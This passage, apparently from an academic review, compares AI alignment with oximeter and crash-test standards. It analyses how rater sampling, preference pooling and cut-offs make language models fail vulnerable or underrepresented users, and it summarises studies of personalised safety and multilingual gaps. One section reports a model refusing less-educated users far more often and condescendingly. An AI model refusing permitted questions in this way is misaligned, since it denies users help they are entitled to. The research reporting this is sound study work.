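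LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system with a perfectly specified objective could still fail because nobody can check what it is doing, or because it serves one group at another's expense. Großmann objects that aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That problem may be easier, though, because people who disagree about values can sometimes agree on a procedure, as they do in elections.

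Both critics concede part of the neutral side's case. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. LaCroix gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has a precise goal, and few people have a direct stake in how that goal is set.

### What cars and oximeters add

Pulse oximetry is a good test of the neutral view because its target is almost as precise as the diamonds in Yudkowsky's example. Everyone agreed that the device should display the true oxygen saturation of arterial blood. Haemoglobin absorbs light the same way in everybody, and the equations could be written without settling a moral question.

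Value judgments entered pulse oximetry through the devices' errors. Whoever chose the calibration volunteers also chose whose readings would be most accurate. The pooled ARMS limit determined how much a large error in a small group would count, and the 92% cut-off determined which errors would change a patient's treatment. None of these choices would have mattered for a device with no error, and in the earlier illustration the unbiased device passed under all three rules. The neutral view therefore holds when engineers can meet a target exactly. The further they miss it, the more it matters who was in the sample, how testers pooled the results and where they set the threshold.

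The target was also incomplete in the car cases. "Protect the occupant" leaves open whether the occupant is wearing a seat belt, and the US airbag rule specified an unbelted man.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why trying harder on the measured goal can make matters worse. In their example from economics, a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores neglects creative problem-solving because the tests don't measure it. A fixed salary can be better, even though it weakens the incentive to raise scores. Similarly, in Klug and colleagues' crash simulations, the firmer belt and airbag that protected the average man's ribs increased the average woman's risk.

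Alignment work also has a sample, pooling and a threshold. The sample includes the people who write example answers and the people who rate them. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) examined 281 papers on aligning language systems with social norms and found that they often defined the target population poorly and seldom gave theoretical reasons for their design choices. A poorly defined population is a similar gap to a body type missing from a crash standard.

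Written principles still leave raters with considerable influence. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl et al., 2025) distinguishes three situations when a rater compares two answers: every relevant principle favours the same answer, the principles conflict, or none of them applies. The rater decides in the last two, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes that these cases make up a large part of the data used to train models. Raters can also misread the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that some raters systematically marked conversations as unsafe because the user had behaved harmfully, even when the model's reply was safe.

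Every pass mark in an evaluation assumes a particular user and setting. An error rate that is tolerable for a doctor who will check each answer may be too high for a patient reading alone at night. The result also depends on who grades the answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models grade the same 5,000 answers against OpenAI's written specification. One flagged 48.1% of them as problematic and the others 35.5% and 36.5%, so a developer could raise a pass rate by more than ten points just by choosing a different judge. Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the specification, not from oversights.

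### How pooling ratings can favour the worse answer

Suppose 100 people will receive either answer A or answer B to the same question. Answer A makes 80 of them slightly better off (+1) and harms the other 20 badly (−10). Answer B leaves everyone as they were (0). In this invented example, comparisons would record that 80 people prefer A and 20 prefer B, but not how much each person gains or loses.

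Four in five people prefer A, but its average effect is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, which is worse than B's. A judge who considered only the worst-off group would prefer B even more strongly.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the scores the model learns. If 80% of raters prefer A, the best fit makes u(A) higher than u(B) by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A developer who then trains an assistant to earn high scores will teach it to give answer A.

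The fitted gap would be the same if the 20 people lost 0.1 each instead of 10, although A's average would then be +0.78 and ranking A higher would be correct. A comparison records only which answer won, so the data can't distinguish a mild dislike from a disaster. Even the pooled oximeter score reflects the size of errors better, because squaring gives large ones extra weight. If the 1s and 10s were errors, the ARMS formula would give √(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100), or about 4.6, which is well over the usual limit of 3.

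*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives. The rater's identity is one example, since developers usually combine ratings anonymously. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to each of the other answers.

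Their example is a chatbot that helps American pupils apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Richer pupils gain a little, while poorer ones miss information that could determine whether they can afford college.

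Borda count can pick a different winner than majority rule. With a third answer, C, in the comparison, sixty raters might rank the answers A, B, C, and forty might rank them B, C, A. A majority ranks A first, but B wins the Borda count, 140 points to 120.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
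| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count. This could be a good result, because B is nobody's last choice. However, A would have won without C, so including C changed the winner even though nobody prefers C to B. The people or programs that write the candidate answers therefore influence the outcome, even if they never rate anything.

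Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if personal differences scatter around each answer's average independently and in the same way for every answer. Ordinary carelessness among raters might roughly meet this condition. Answers A and B don't meet it, since people differ greatly over A and not at all over B. No method that receives only comparisons can recover the average ranking in every case. The average may also not be the right goal, because a rule that gives full weight to strong feelings gives more power to people with extreme ones.

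The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out. In practice, developers have a few comparisons for each prompt and a model that generalises from one prompt to another, so the rule they are applying is harder to identify. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant straight from the comparisons without a reward model, also favours answers by Borda count when there is enough data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that these training methods "are not value-neutral optimization procedures", because each one amounts to a rule for collective decisions.

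Researchers have proposed several repairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters may disagree for reasons the model can't detect. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) keeps each rater's identity. It learns a small set of basic reward models and gives each rater their own mixture of them, and a separate voting rule then picks the answer. Somebody still has to choose that rule, but the choice is explicit.

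One common way of cleaning up ratings could make the problem in this example worse. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes models that estimate how reliable each rater is. One of them treats a rater's choices as a blend of the shared ranking and its exact reverse, so someone who nearly always disagrees with the others appears to be reading the scale upside down. If the 20 people disagreed with the other 80 on most questions, the model could count their votes for B as evidence for A. In practice the damage would be limited, because a minority probably agrees with the majority about most things. The method is still useful against raters who click at random, but a developer can't tell from the reliability score alone whether a rater is careless or in the minority.

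### Four predictions

If alignment resembles the engineering cases, models should fail particular groups while their average scores look good. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly for most users but 60% for a group that makes up 5% of the test (invented figures). Its overall score is 88.5%, only slightly lower than the score for most users. Researchers can test the prediction by scoring each group separately, if each group is large enough and someone recorded who the users or raters were. The prediction would be wrong if group scores usually differed from the average by no more than chance would produce. Only some oximeters read higher on dark skin, so the prediction should also hold for only some models.

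Gaps should also be widest for the people who were hardest to sample, because testers tend to use whoever is available, as crash researchers did with military volunteers. For a chatbot, the available people are paid online raters and people who have written a lot of public text. Unlike an explanation based on prejudice, this one predicts small gaps for a group that faces prejudice but is well represented in the data, and large gaps for a group that nobody dislikes but few developers can reach. The explanation has limits, since engineers had measurements of average women and still built no frontal dummy from them.

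Researchers had measured the oximeter bias by 2005, but the FDA's stricter guidance was still a draft in 2026. AI researchers should therefore expect some failures to be known for years before the standard changes. That prediction is hard to refute, since some standard is always out of date. A more specific prediction is that developers and regulators will respond much faster to evidence of harm to identifiable people than to a measured average error. To test it, a researcher could record when each failure was first published, when someone first documented harm, and when the usual tests changed. If developers regularly changed their tests within months of the first laboratory report, the prediction would be wrong. The Borda result dates from December 2023, and *Open Problems* still described it as a property of widely used methods in February 2026, which is a short delay by the standards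 of medical devices.

A small difference between two groups' average scores should become a large difference in outcomes when a system acts only on scores above a cut-off. Suppose a safety filter scores messages for danger and blocks those above a cut-off. The scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve, and the cut-off is two standard deviations above the average, so the filter wrongly blocks 2.3% of them. If harmless messages in a certain dialect score half a standard deviation higher, the filter blocks 6.7% of them, almost three times as many. Raising the cut-off to three standard deviations would block fewer messages from everybody, but the ratio would rise to about 4.6. The prediction applies only to systems that use a cut-off, and a researcher could check it on one such system by comparing the gap in raw scores with the gap in what users experience.

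### Would a more varied team have prevented the failures?

Many critics of AI research say its researchers are too narrow a group. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes Ahmed and colleagues' complaint that AI safety researchers' proposals have "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". A 2025 review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, also found a technical focus, and warned that a small group of developers could set values that affect people who don't share them.

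The car and oximeter cases only partly support the idea that a more varied team would have prevented such failures. The FDA's 2013 guidance already mentioned dark skin, and the engineers who chose the dummy sizes had recommended an average-sized female dummy. In both cases somebody had noticed these users, but the pass mark didn't depend on how well the product worked for them. Volvo and NHTSA's airbag investigators examined real crashes and found problems the official tests had missed.

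A varied team may matter more at an earlier stage, when people decide what to measure. The usual injury scale counts most whiplash as minor, and somebody who had lived with it for years might have objected. Designers who treat themselves as the typical user are also less likely to miss a need that a colleague has. None of these cases compares a varied team with a uniform one, so this is a guess. Measuring each group separately has a better record and works whoever is on the team, but someone must first think of the group, and a varied team could help with that.

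### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike an oximeter, a chatbot can ask its user questions. Christiano expects an aligned system to weigh how much a decision matters to the user, how sure the system is of its guess and how annoying a question would be. In the example with answers A and B, if one question reveals which group a user is in but lowers every user's benefit by 0.1, the system can give A to the 80 and B to the 20. The average benefit is then 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7, compared with 0 for giving everyone B and −1.2 for giving everyone A.

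Developers could still train away a model's ability to ask questions. In the study of safety raters, some raters marked a model's follow-up questions as harmful when the subject was harmful. If such ratings were common, a reward model would learn to penalise questions. Asking also works only when the user knows the relevant fact and is willing to share it. A pupil who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask about it, though the chatbot could ask about family income.

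Developers can change software much faster than engineers can develop a crash dummy or redesign a car. They can update a chatbot's instructions for every user in a day, so the third prediction is less certain for AI than for medical devices. But someone still has to detect a fault before developers can fix it, and frequent changes make old test results less useful. The EXAKT study of home oximeters took two years, and a developer may replace a language model more than once in that time. Großmann argues that widespread use of AI may also change the preferences developers are trying to match.

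Alignment often has no equivalent of the blood sample that shows whether an oximeter is right. A chatbot's ratings are frequently both the measurement and the standard, so there is nothing else to check them against. Gabriel argues that people can be mistaken about what is good, so even a perfect record of their opinions would not settle what is good. Some tasks do have a reference, such as whether a program runs or a date is correct, and for these researchers can compare accuracy between groups much as they do for oximeters. Questions of tone, advice or politics are more like the crash records, which have no such reference.

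Adapting answers to the user would avoid many of the problems of a default user, but the system would need information about each person. The kidney formula shows the risk of guessing that information from a group label. If a chatbot inferred from a pupil's spelling that the family was poor, it would be wrong about many pupils and might insult some. Asking about income is closer to measuring cystatin C, because it obtains the relevant fact instead of a proxy. Either way, the company holds a record of who is poor. A reward model with separate weights for each person likewise contains a profile of each person's tastes and opinions.

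The company could use the same record to mention grants or to sell expensive loans. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, to AI systems that shop for their users. It argues that the usual goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness aren't enough, and proposes adding duties of loyalty and disclosure. A shopping agent with access to its user's income would then have to use that information in the user's interest and disclose any conflict between the user's interests and the seller's. An oximeter maker doesn't need this rule, because the device measures light passing through a finger and collects very little other information about its owner.

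## What tests of language models show

Researchers can vary a chatbot's user much as engineers swap dummies on a crash-test sled. They ask the same question after different short biographies of the user and compare the answers. They can also keep the answer fixed and change what its grader knows about the reader. Most of the users in these experiments are invented, so the results are closer to laboratory tests of oximeters than to hospital records.

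### Failures that an average score hides

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had the same answers graded for different users. They wrote questions about health and money that anyone might ask, based on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model, o3, graded the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the client in the profile.

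| Client's vulnerability | Graded for a generic user | Graded for the client |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, money questions | 5 | about the same |
| Medium, health questions | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

The grader's generic user seems to be someone whose life is in fairly good order. Suppose nine users in ten get answers that score 5.5 and the tenth gets answers that score 3 (the shares are invented). The average is 5.25, which is higher than the generic score, so a developer who looked only at averages would see nothing wrong.

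Kempermann and colleagues tested whether it helps when vulnerable people mention their circumstances, by adding one, three or five facts about the client to the question. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic grade. The facts ordinary users said they would mention were nearly the same ones professionals considered most relevant, so people seem to know what is relevant.

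The study's weak point is its grader, o3, whose scores no expert checked, as Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge. The grader may also mark down any answer, however good, after reading a list of someone's troubles.

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit and half synthetic. The models averaged 2.8 out of 5 when they saw only the question and 4.0 when they also saw details about the user, such as age, health and emotional state. The grader, GPT-4o, also saw the user's details. Its scores agreed closely with those of three people on 350 sample cases, with a correlation of 0.92.

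Part of that gain follows from the scoring. A third of the marks are for fitting the answer to the user's situation, which is hard to do without knowing it. The six models are also old by 2026 standards. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) found that 18 widely used models had failures of the same general kind and that prompting a model to reason step by step helped.

Wu and colleagues also built a system that chooses which facts to ask the user for. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%. This supports the idea that a chatbot can avoid assuming a default user by asking questions.

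*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) comes closest to field records. The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from another company, graded the answers on Kempermann and colleagues' scale, once in isolation and once with a profile that the researchers had compiled from the user's earlier conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as high-risk if any answer in it scored 3 or less.

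About one conversation in five looked high-risk when judged without information about the user. With that information, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice went from among the safest topics to among the riskiest, because heavy lifting or fasting is harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

About four-fifths of the conversations had looked safe, but about a quarter of those were unsafe for the person asking. That is about 20 in every 100 conversations, more than the net rise in unsafe ones, so roughly 3 to 7 in every 100 must have changed from unsafe to safe. Knowing the user therefore made some answers look safer, as Kempermann and colleagues found for clients with few problems.

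In each country, between 52% and 62% of users had received at least one high-risk answer. If every user had held the average of about 12 health conversations, with the same risk each time, the figure would have been over 90%. Either some people ask about their health far more than others, or the risk is concentrated in certain people.

These conversations are real, but a model graded them. One of the researchers read 100 conversations per country and could name a concrete fault in all 128 that the grader had flagged, but this doesn't show how many faulty ones the grader missed. The EXAKT study could check each oximeter against a blood sample, but here no doctor examined the users, and nobody recorded whether they followed the advice. The conversations also include no users from rich countries, so they can't show whether Nigerians get worse answers than Americans.

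Comparisons between groups come mostly from adding a biography of the user to the prompt. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added biographies before 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. On the misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. On the science questions, GPT-4's drop was small enough to be due to chance. The models differed more in how often they refused to answer.

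| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for a less educated foreign user with poor English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.6% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking. Country mattered less. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for those from Iran, but the other two models showed essentially no difference between the US, Iran and China. The researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may exaggerate the effects. Developers have since replaced all three models.

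A newer experiment found that biographies still change the answers. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked three recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, 97 questions from an online forum about eating disorders. They asked each question once on its own and 16 times with biographies that varied the user's race, sex and body mass index. Most of the biographies also mentioned an eating disorder.

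High-risk answers were about twice as common without a biography, although the wording of many questions hinted that the writer was unwell. The models' default user therefore seems to be someone without an eating disorder. Clearly mentioning an eating disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points. Answers also differed by race, sex and, most of all, body size. Wang and colleagues say this pattern fits the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women, which could leave other patients with less protection.

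An average score can hide a failure within a single answer. Wang and colleagues use a Claude model to rate each answer on seven kinds of harm, with 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high. The safety score is the total divided by 14. An answer rated high risk for encouraging disordered eating but low risk on the other six kinds of harm therefore scores 12/14, or 86%. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting each kind of harm separately.

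*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) tried to identify the default user directly by comparing the text that five models produced with and without a stated persona. The text changed least when the persona was middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, white and politically centrist. The reason may be that people seldom mention these traits, so naming them adds little. Similar wording also does not show whether the answers were good.

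A model's default user can also change during a conversation. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes conversations in which users never stated their sex, age or ethnicity but mentioned things stereotypically linked to a group. When asked directly, the models almost never attributed a group to these users. But classifiers applied to the models' internal states showed that the models' representation of the user had shifted towards the stereotype. A developer who only asked the model would miss this shift.

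Laboratory tests give good support to the prediction that averages hide failures. As with oximeters, the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. The evidence is strongest for people in difficult circumstances and more mixed for sex, race and nationality.

### People who are hard to sample

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested models before and after alignment training, which can show at which stage a gap appears. The models had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses. Before alignment, models got about 5% or 8% right, whichever variety of English the players spoke. The table shows how many percentage points two versions of the model Mistral 7B gained when developers trained them on example answers.

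| Version | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Results improved for every dialect, but the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17.1 points. Most of that increase came from training on example answers. The later stage, training on preferences between answers, changed the gap little. Studying only the raters would therefore have missed the main source of the increase.

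For languages, the same experiments are good evidence for the sampling explanation. Tülu's developers meant to train the model on English, but about 13% of their examples turned out to be in other languages, and the model improved in most of the nine languages tested. Only 71 of the some 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and the model's answers to questions about Bengali passages got 8.2% worse. Another model, Zephyr, was trained on examples that were 99.9% English, and it got worse in six of the nine languages.

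The dialect results fit less well. Nigerian speakers gained more than Indian speakers, though Indian English is probably better represented online. Ryan and colleagues also found that one reward model scored 99.4% of other countries below the US. But the language model trained on its scores did not show the bias, so a fault in one part of the process doesn't always reach the user.

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) also found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the model that graded the answers was biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some answers between English and Hindi. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so answer quality depends on how much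 of their writing reaches developers rather than on the number of speakers.

People who write in imperfect English also get worse answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made 190,911 variants of real requests for help with writing and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The answers to the least fluent requests were substantially worse. The models mirrored the users' vocabulary and style of argument, though not their spelling mistakes.

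The gap between languages in refusing harmful requests, however, has nearly disappeared in some tests. Earlier researchers had found that models gave unsafe answers much more often in languages with little training data. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats that test with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. The rate of unsafe answers was 24.5% in languages such as Bengali and Swahili and 22.2% in languages such as English and Chinese. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap was within one percentage point in either direction.

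The 2.3-point difference is small, and the researchers call it statistically insignificant. With 81,900 answers, a gap of that size would normally be significant, so they may have run the test on a much smaller number of averages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations were less safe in English than in languages with little data.

Government institutes also found a small gap between English and other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how an international network of AI safety institutes jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the models' instructions. People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's, and every language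 scored within about 10 to 15% of English. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, scoring 8% and 14% below the best of them.

The institutes also had a model judge the answers and compared its verdicts with those of people who spoke each language. The model and the people disagreed on almost one in five Japanese answers, about one in seven Telugu answers and one in ten Mandarin answers. They disagreed on at most one in twenty answers in Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay, and the rates for Korean, French and Farsi were in between.

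If scarce data caused the judge's errors, Kiswahili should have had a high rate of disagreement and Japanese a low one. Each language had its own small group of human judges, and some groups may have been stricter than others, which could explain the discrepancy. The comparison therefore mixes the model's errors with differences between the groups.

The translated questions also still assumed a default user. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. A correct answer for a user in Canada could therefore fail the test, and nobody had noticed this gap in the specification until someone asked where the user lived.

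The prediction is harder to test on the people who rate answers, because developers seldom publish who they are. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that outsiders know little about the raters behind most reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) offers some indirect evidence by comparing reward models' preferences with the survey answers of different demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched the public overall, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across models. We would expect this if the developers drew on similar raters or texts, though it doesn't prove that they did.

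Researchers have built datasets that record who the raters are. An early one, *DICES Dataset* (2023), has many safety ratings of each conversation and keeps the spread of votes instead of a single verdict. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found that most demographic groups each had some answers that they consistently considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe, a disagreement that a majority vote would remove.

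The remedy proposed there is to add each group's own rules to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. This resembles a worst-group rule and has the same drawback. If ten groups each wrongly objected to a different 3% of harmless answers, the combined rules would flag 30% of them. That would make the assistant nearly useless for some purposes.

Group membership may also be the wrong thing to record. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier findings that raters' individual habits and moral values predict their safety ratings better than their demographic group does. But collecting that information costs more, and culture still explained some disagreement in two general datasets. Oximeter testing involves a similar choice between recording race and measuring skin tone.

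Finally, some gaps have little to do with sampling. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports how four models explained maths and science problems to students with different profiles. All four gave more complex explanations to students from high-income families, in both Indian and American settings. Caste, race and gender mostly made no significant difference. People on low incomes are not obviously hard to recruit, since many paid online raters earn little. The models seem to treat income as a sign of ability. Developers may also have tested for bias by race and gender but not income, though that is a guess.

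The sampling prediction therefore does well on the quality of answers in different languages, poorly on refusals, and can't yet be judged for raters.

### How quickly the tests change

The third prediction was that developers would respond slowly to measured errors and quickly to evidence of harm to identifiable people. Nobody seems to have collected the dates needed to check this, and the available evidence is only partial.

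The safety institutes' joint tests are one example of a test changing. In February 2025, the institutes concluded that literal translations were not enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each language and culture. They repeated the exercise in July 2025 with AI agents. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), they used two judge models instead of one and recorded more detail about each answer. They made these easier improvements within five months, but they again started from English datasets and translated them into eight languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later joint exercise, so it isn't possible to say whether the institutes would have stopped starting from English datasets next.

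Claims about multilingual testing can also overstate what was tested. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) points out that developers often report having evaluated a model in a certain number of languages, and readers assume that each test was about as thorough as the English one. An audit of 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French found that the gaps were mostly worse for languages with fewer resources. The auditors did not count a new evaluation of an existing set of prompts as an independent dataset. Without such a rule, a developer could make one English test look like many, as an oximeter maker can take 200 readings from ten volunteers.

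The safety gap between languages nearly disappeared without anyone first documenting an injured user, which counts against the prediction. After a public test produced an embarrassing result, the newest models from the largest developers did well on it. Developers may have trained their models with this test in mind, or general improvement in other languages may have closed the gap as a side effect.

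Other problems persisted through model upgrades. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each generation of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. This does not necessarily mean that the models got worse. They scored each conversation by its worst answer, so longer conversations had more chances to count as high-risk, and people may have had longer or more serious conversations with better models.

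Testers can at least find gaps in a written specification much faster than engineers can find them in a crash standard. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* describes how researchers generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and giving sound business advice, and looked for disagreement among the responses of 12 models. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where OpenAI's models had disagreed strongly.

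When every model trained on a specification fails, the fault is probably in the specification, and the researchers did find contradictions between its principles. Where it left room for interpretation, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. The requests varied the values at stake but not the user, so the method has not yet shown whose circumstances a specification leaves out. Researchers could adapt the method by giving models the same request from many different users.

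### Small gaps and cut-offs

Few studies report both a gap in average scores and the resulting gap in outcomes, but the health conversations allow a rough check. The average safety score was 5.45 in Nigeria and 5.00 in Pakistan, less than half a point apart on a seven-point scale. The high-risk share was 28% higher in Pakistan (26.3%) than in Nigeria (20.6%). The share of answers at the very bottom of the scale, which the grader considered highly dangerous, ranged from 4.4% to 6.0% across the four countries, so the highest was 36% above the lowest.

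As predicted, the ratio grew as the cut-off became stricter, but only modestly. A fifth of conversations fail the cut-off, so it is not far out in the tail, and a small shift changes the failing share proportionally less than in the earlier example of a filter that blocked 2.3% of messages. The difference may come from what users asked about rather than from the answers. Requests for general health information, which were seldom high-risk, made up nearly half of the Nigerian conversations but 31% of the Pakistani ones. Pakistani users asked more often about fitness and emotional wellbeing.

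Poole-Dayan and colleagues' result for Claude seems to fit the prediction better, because refusal is all-or-nothing and its rate tripled for one kind of user. But they had no underlying score to compare it with, so the model might have been slightly more cautious with all such users or very cautious about a few subjects. They found that Claude refused to answer less-educated users from Iran and Russia on particular topics, including nuclear power, anatomy and drugs, which suggests the second explanation.

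Safety filters would be the best place to look. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) describes tests of such filters, called guard models, in English and African languages. All the model families scored highest in English, which led the researchers to call English tests a "deceptive ceiling". However, they measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

Suppose filters for two languages are each tested on 100 harmful messages (the figures are invented). The first catches 90 and wrongly blocks 30 harmless messages, while the second catches 75 and wrongly blocks 8. Both have an F1 of 0.82, but the first blocks nearly four times as many harmless messages, and the second lets through more than twice as many harmful ones. F1, like ARMS, does not show this difference.
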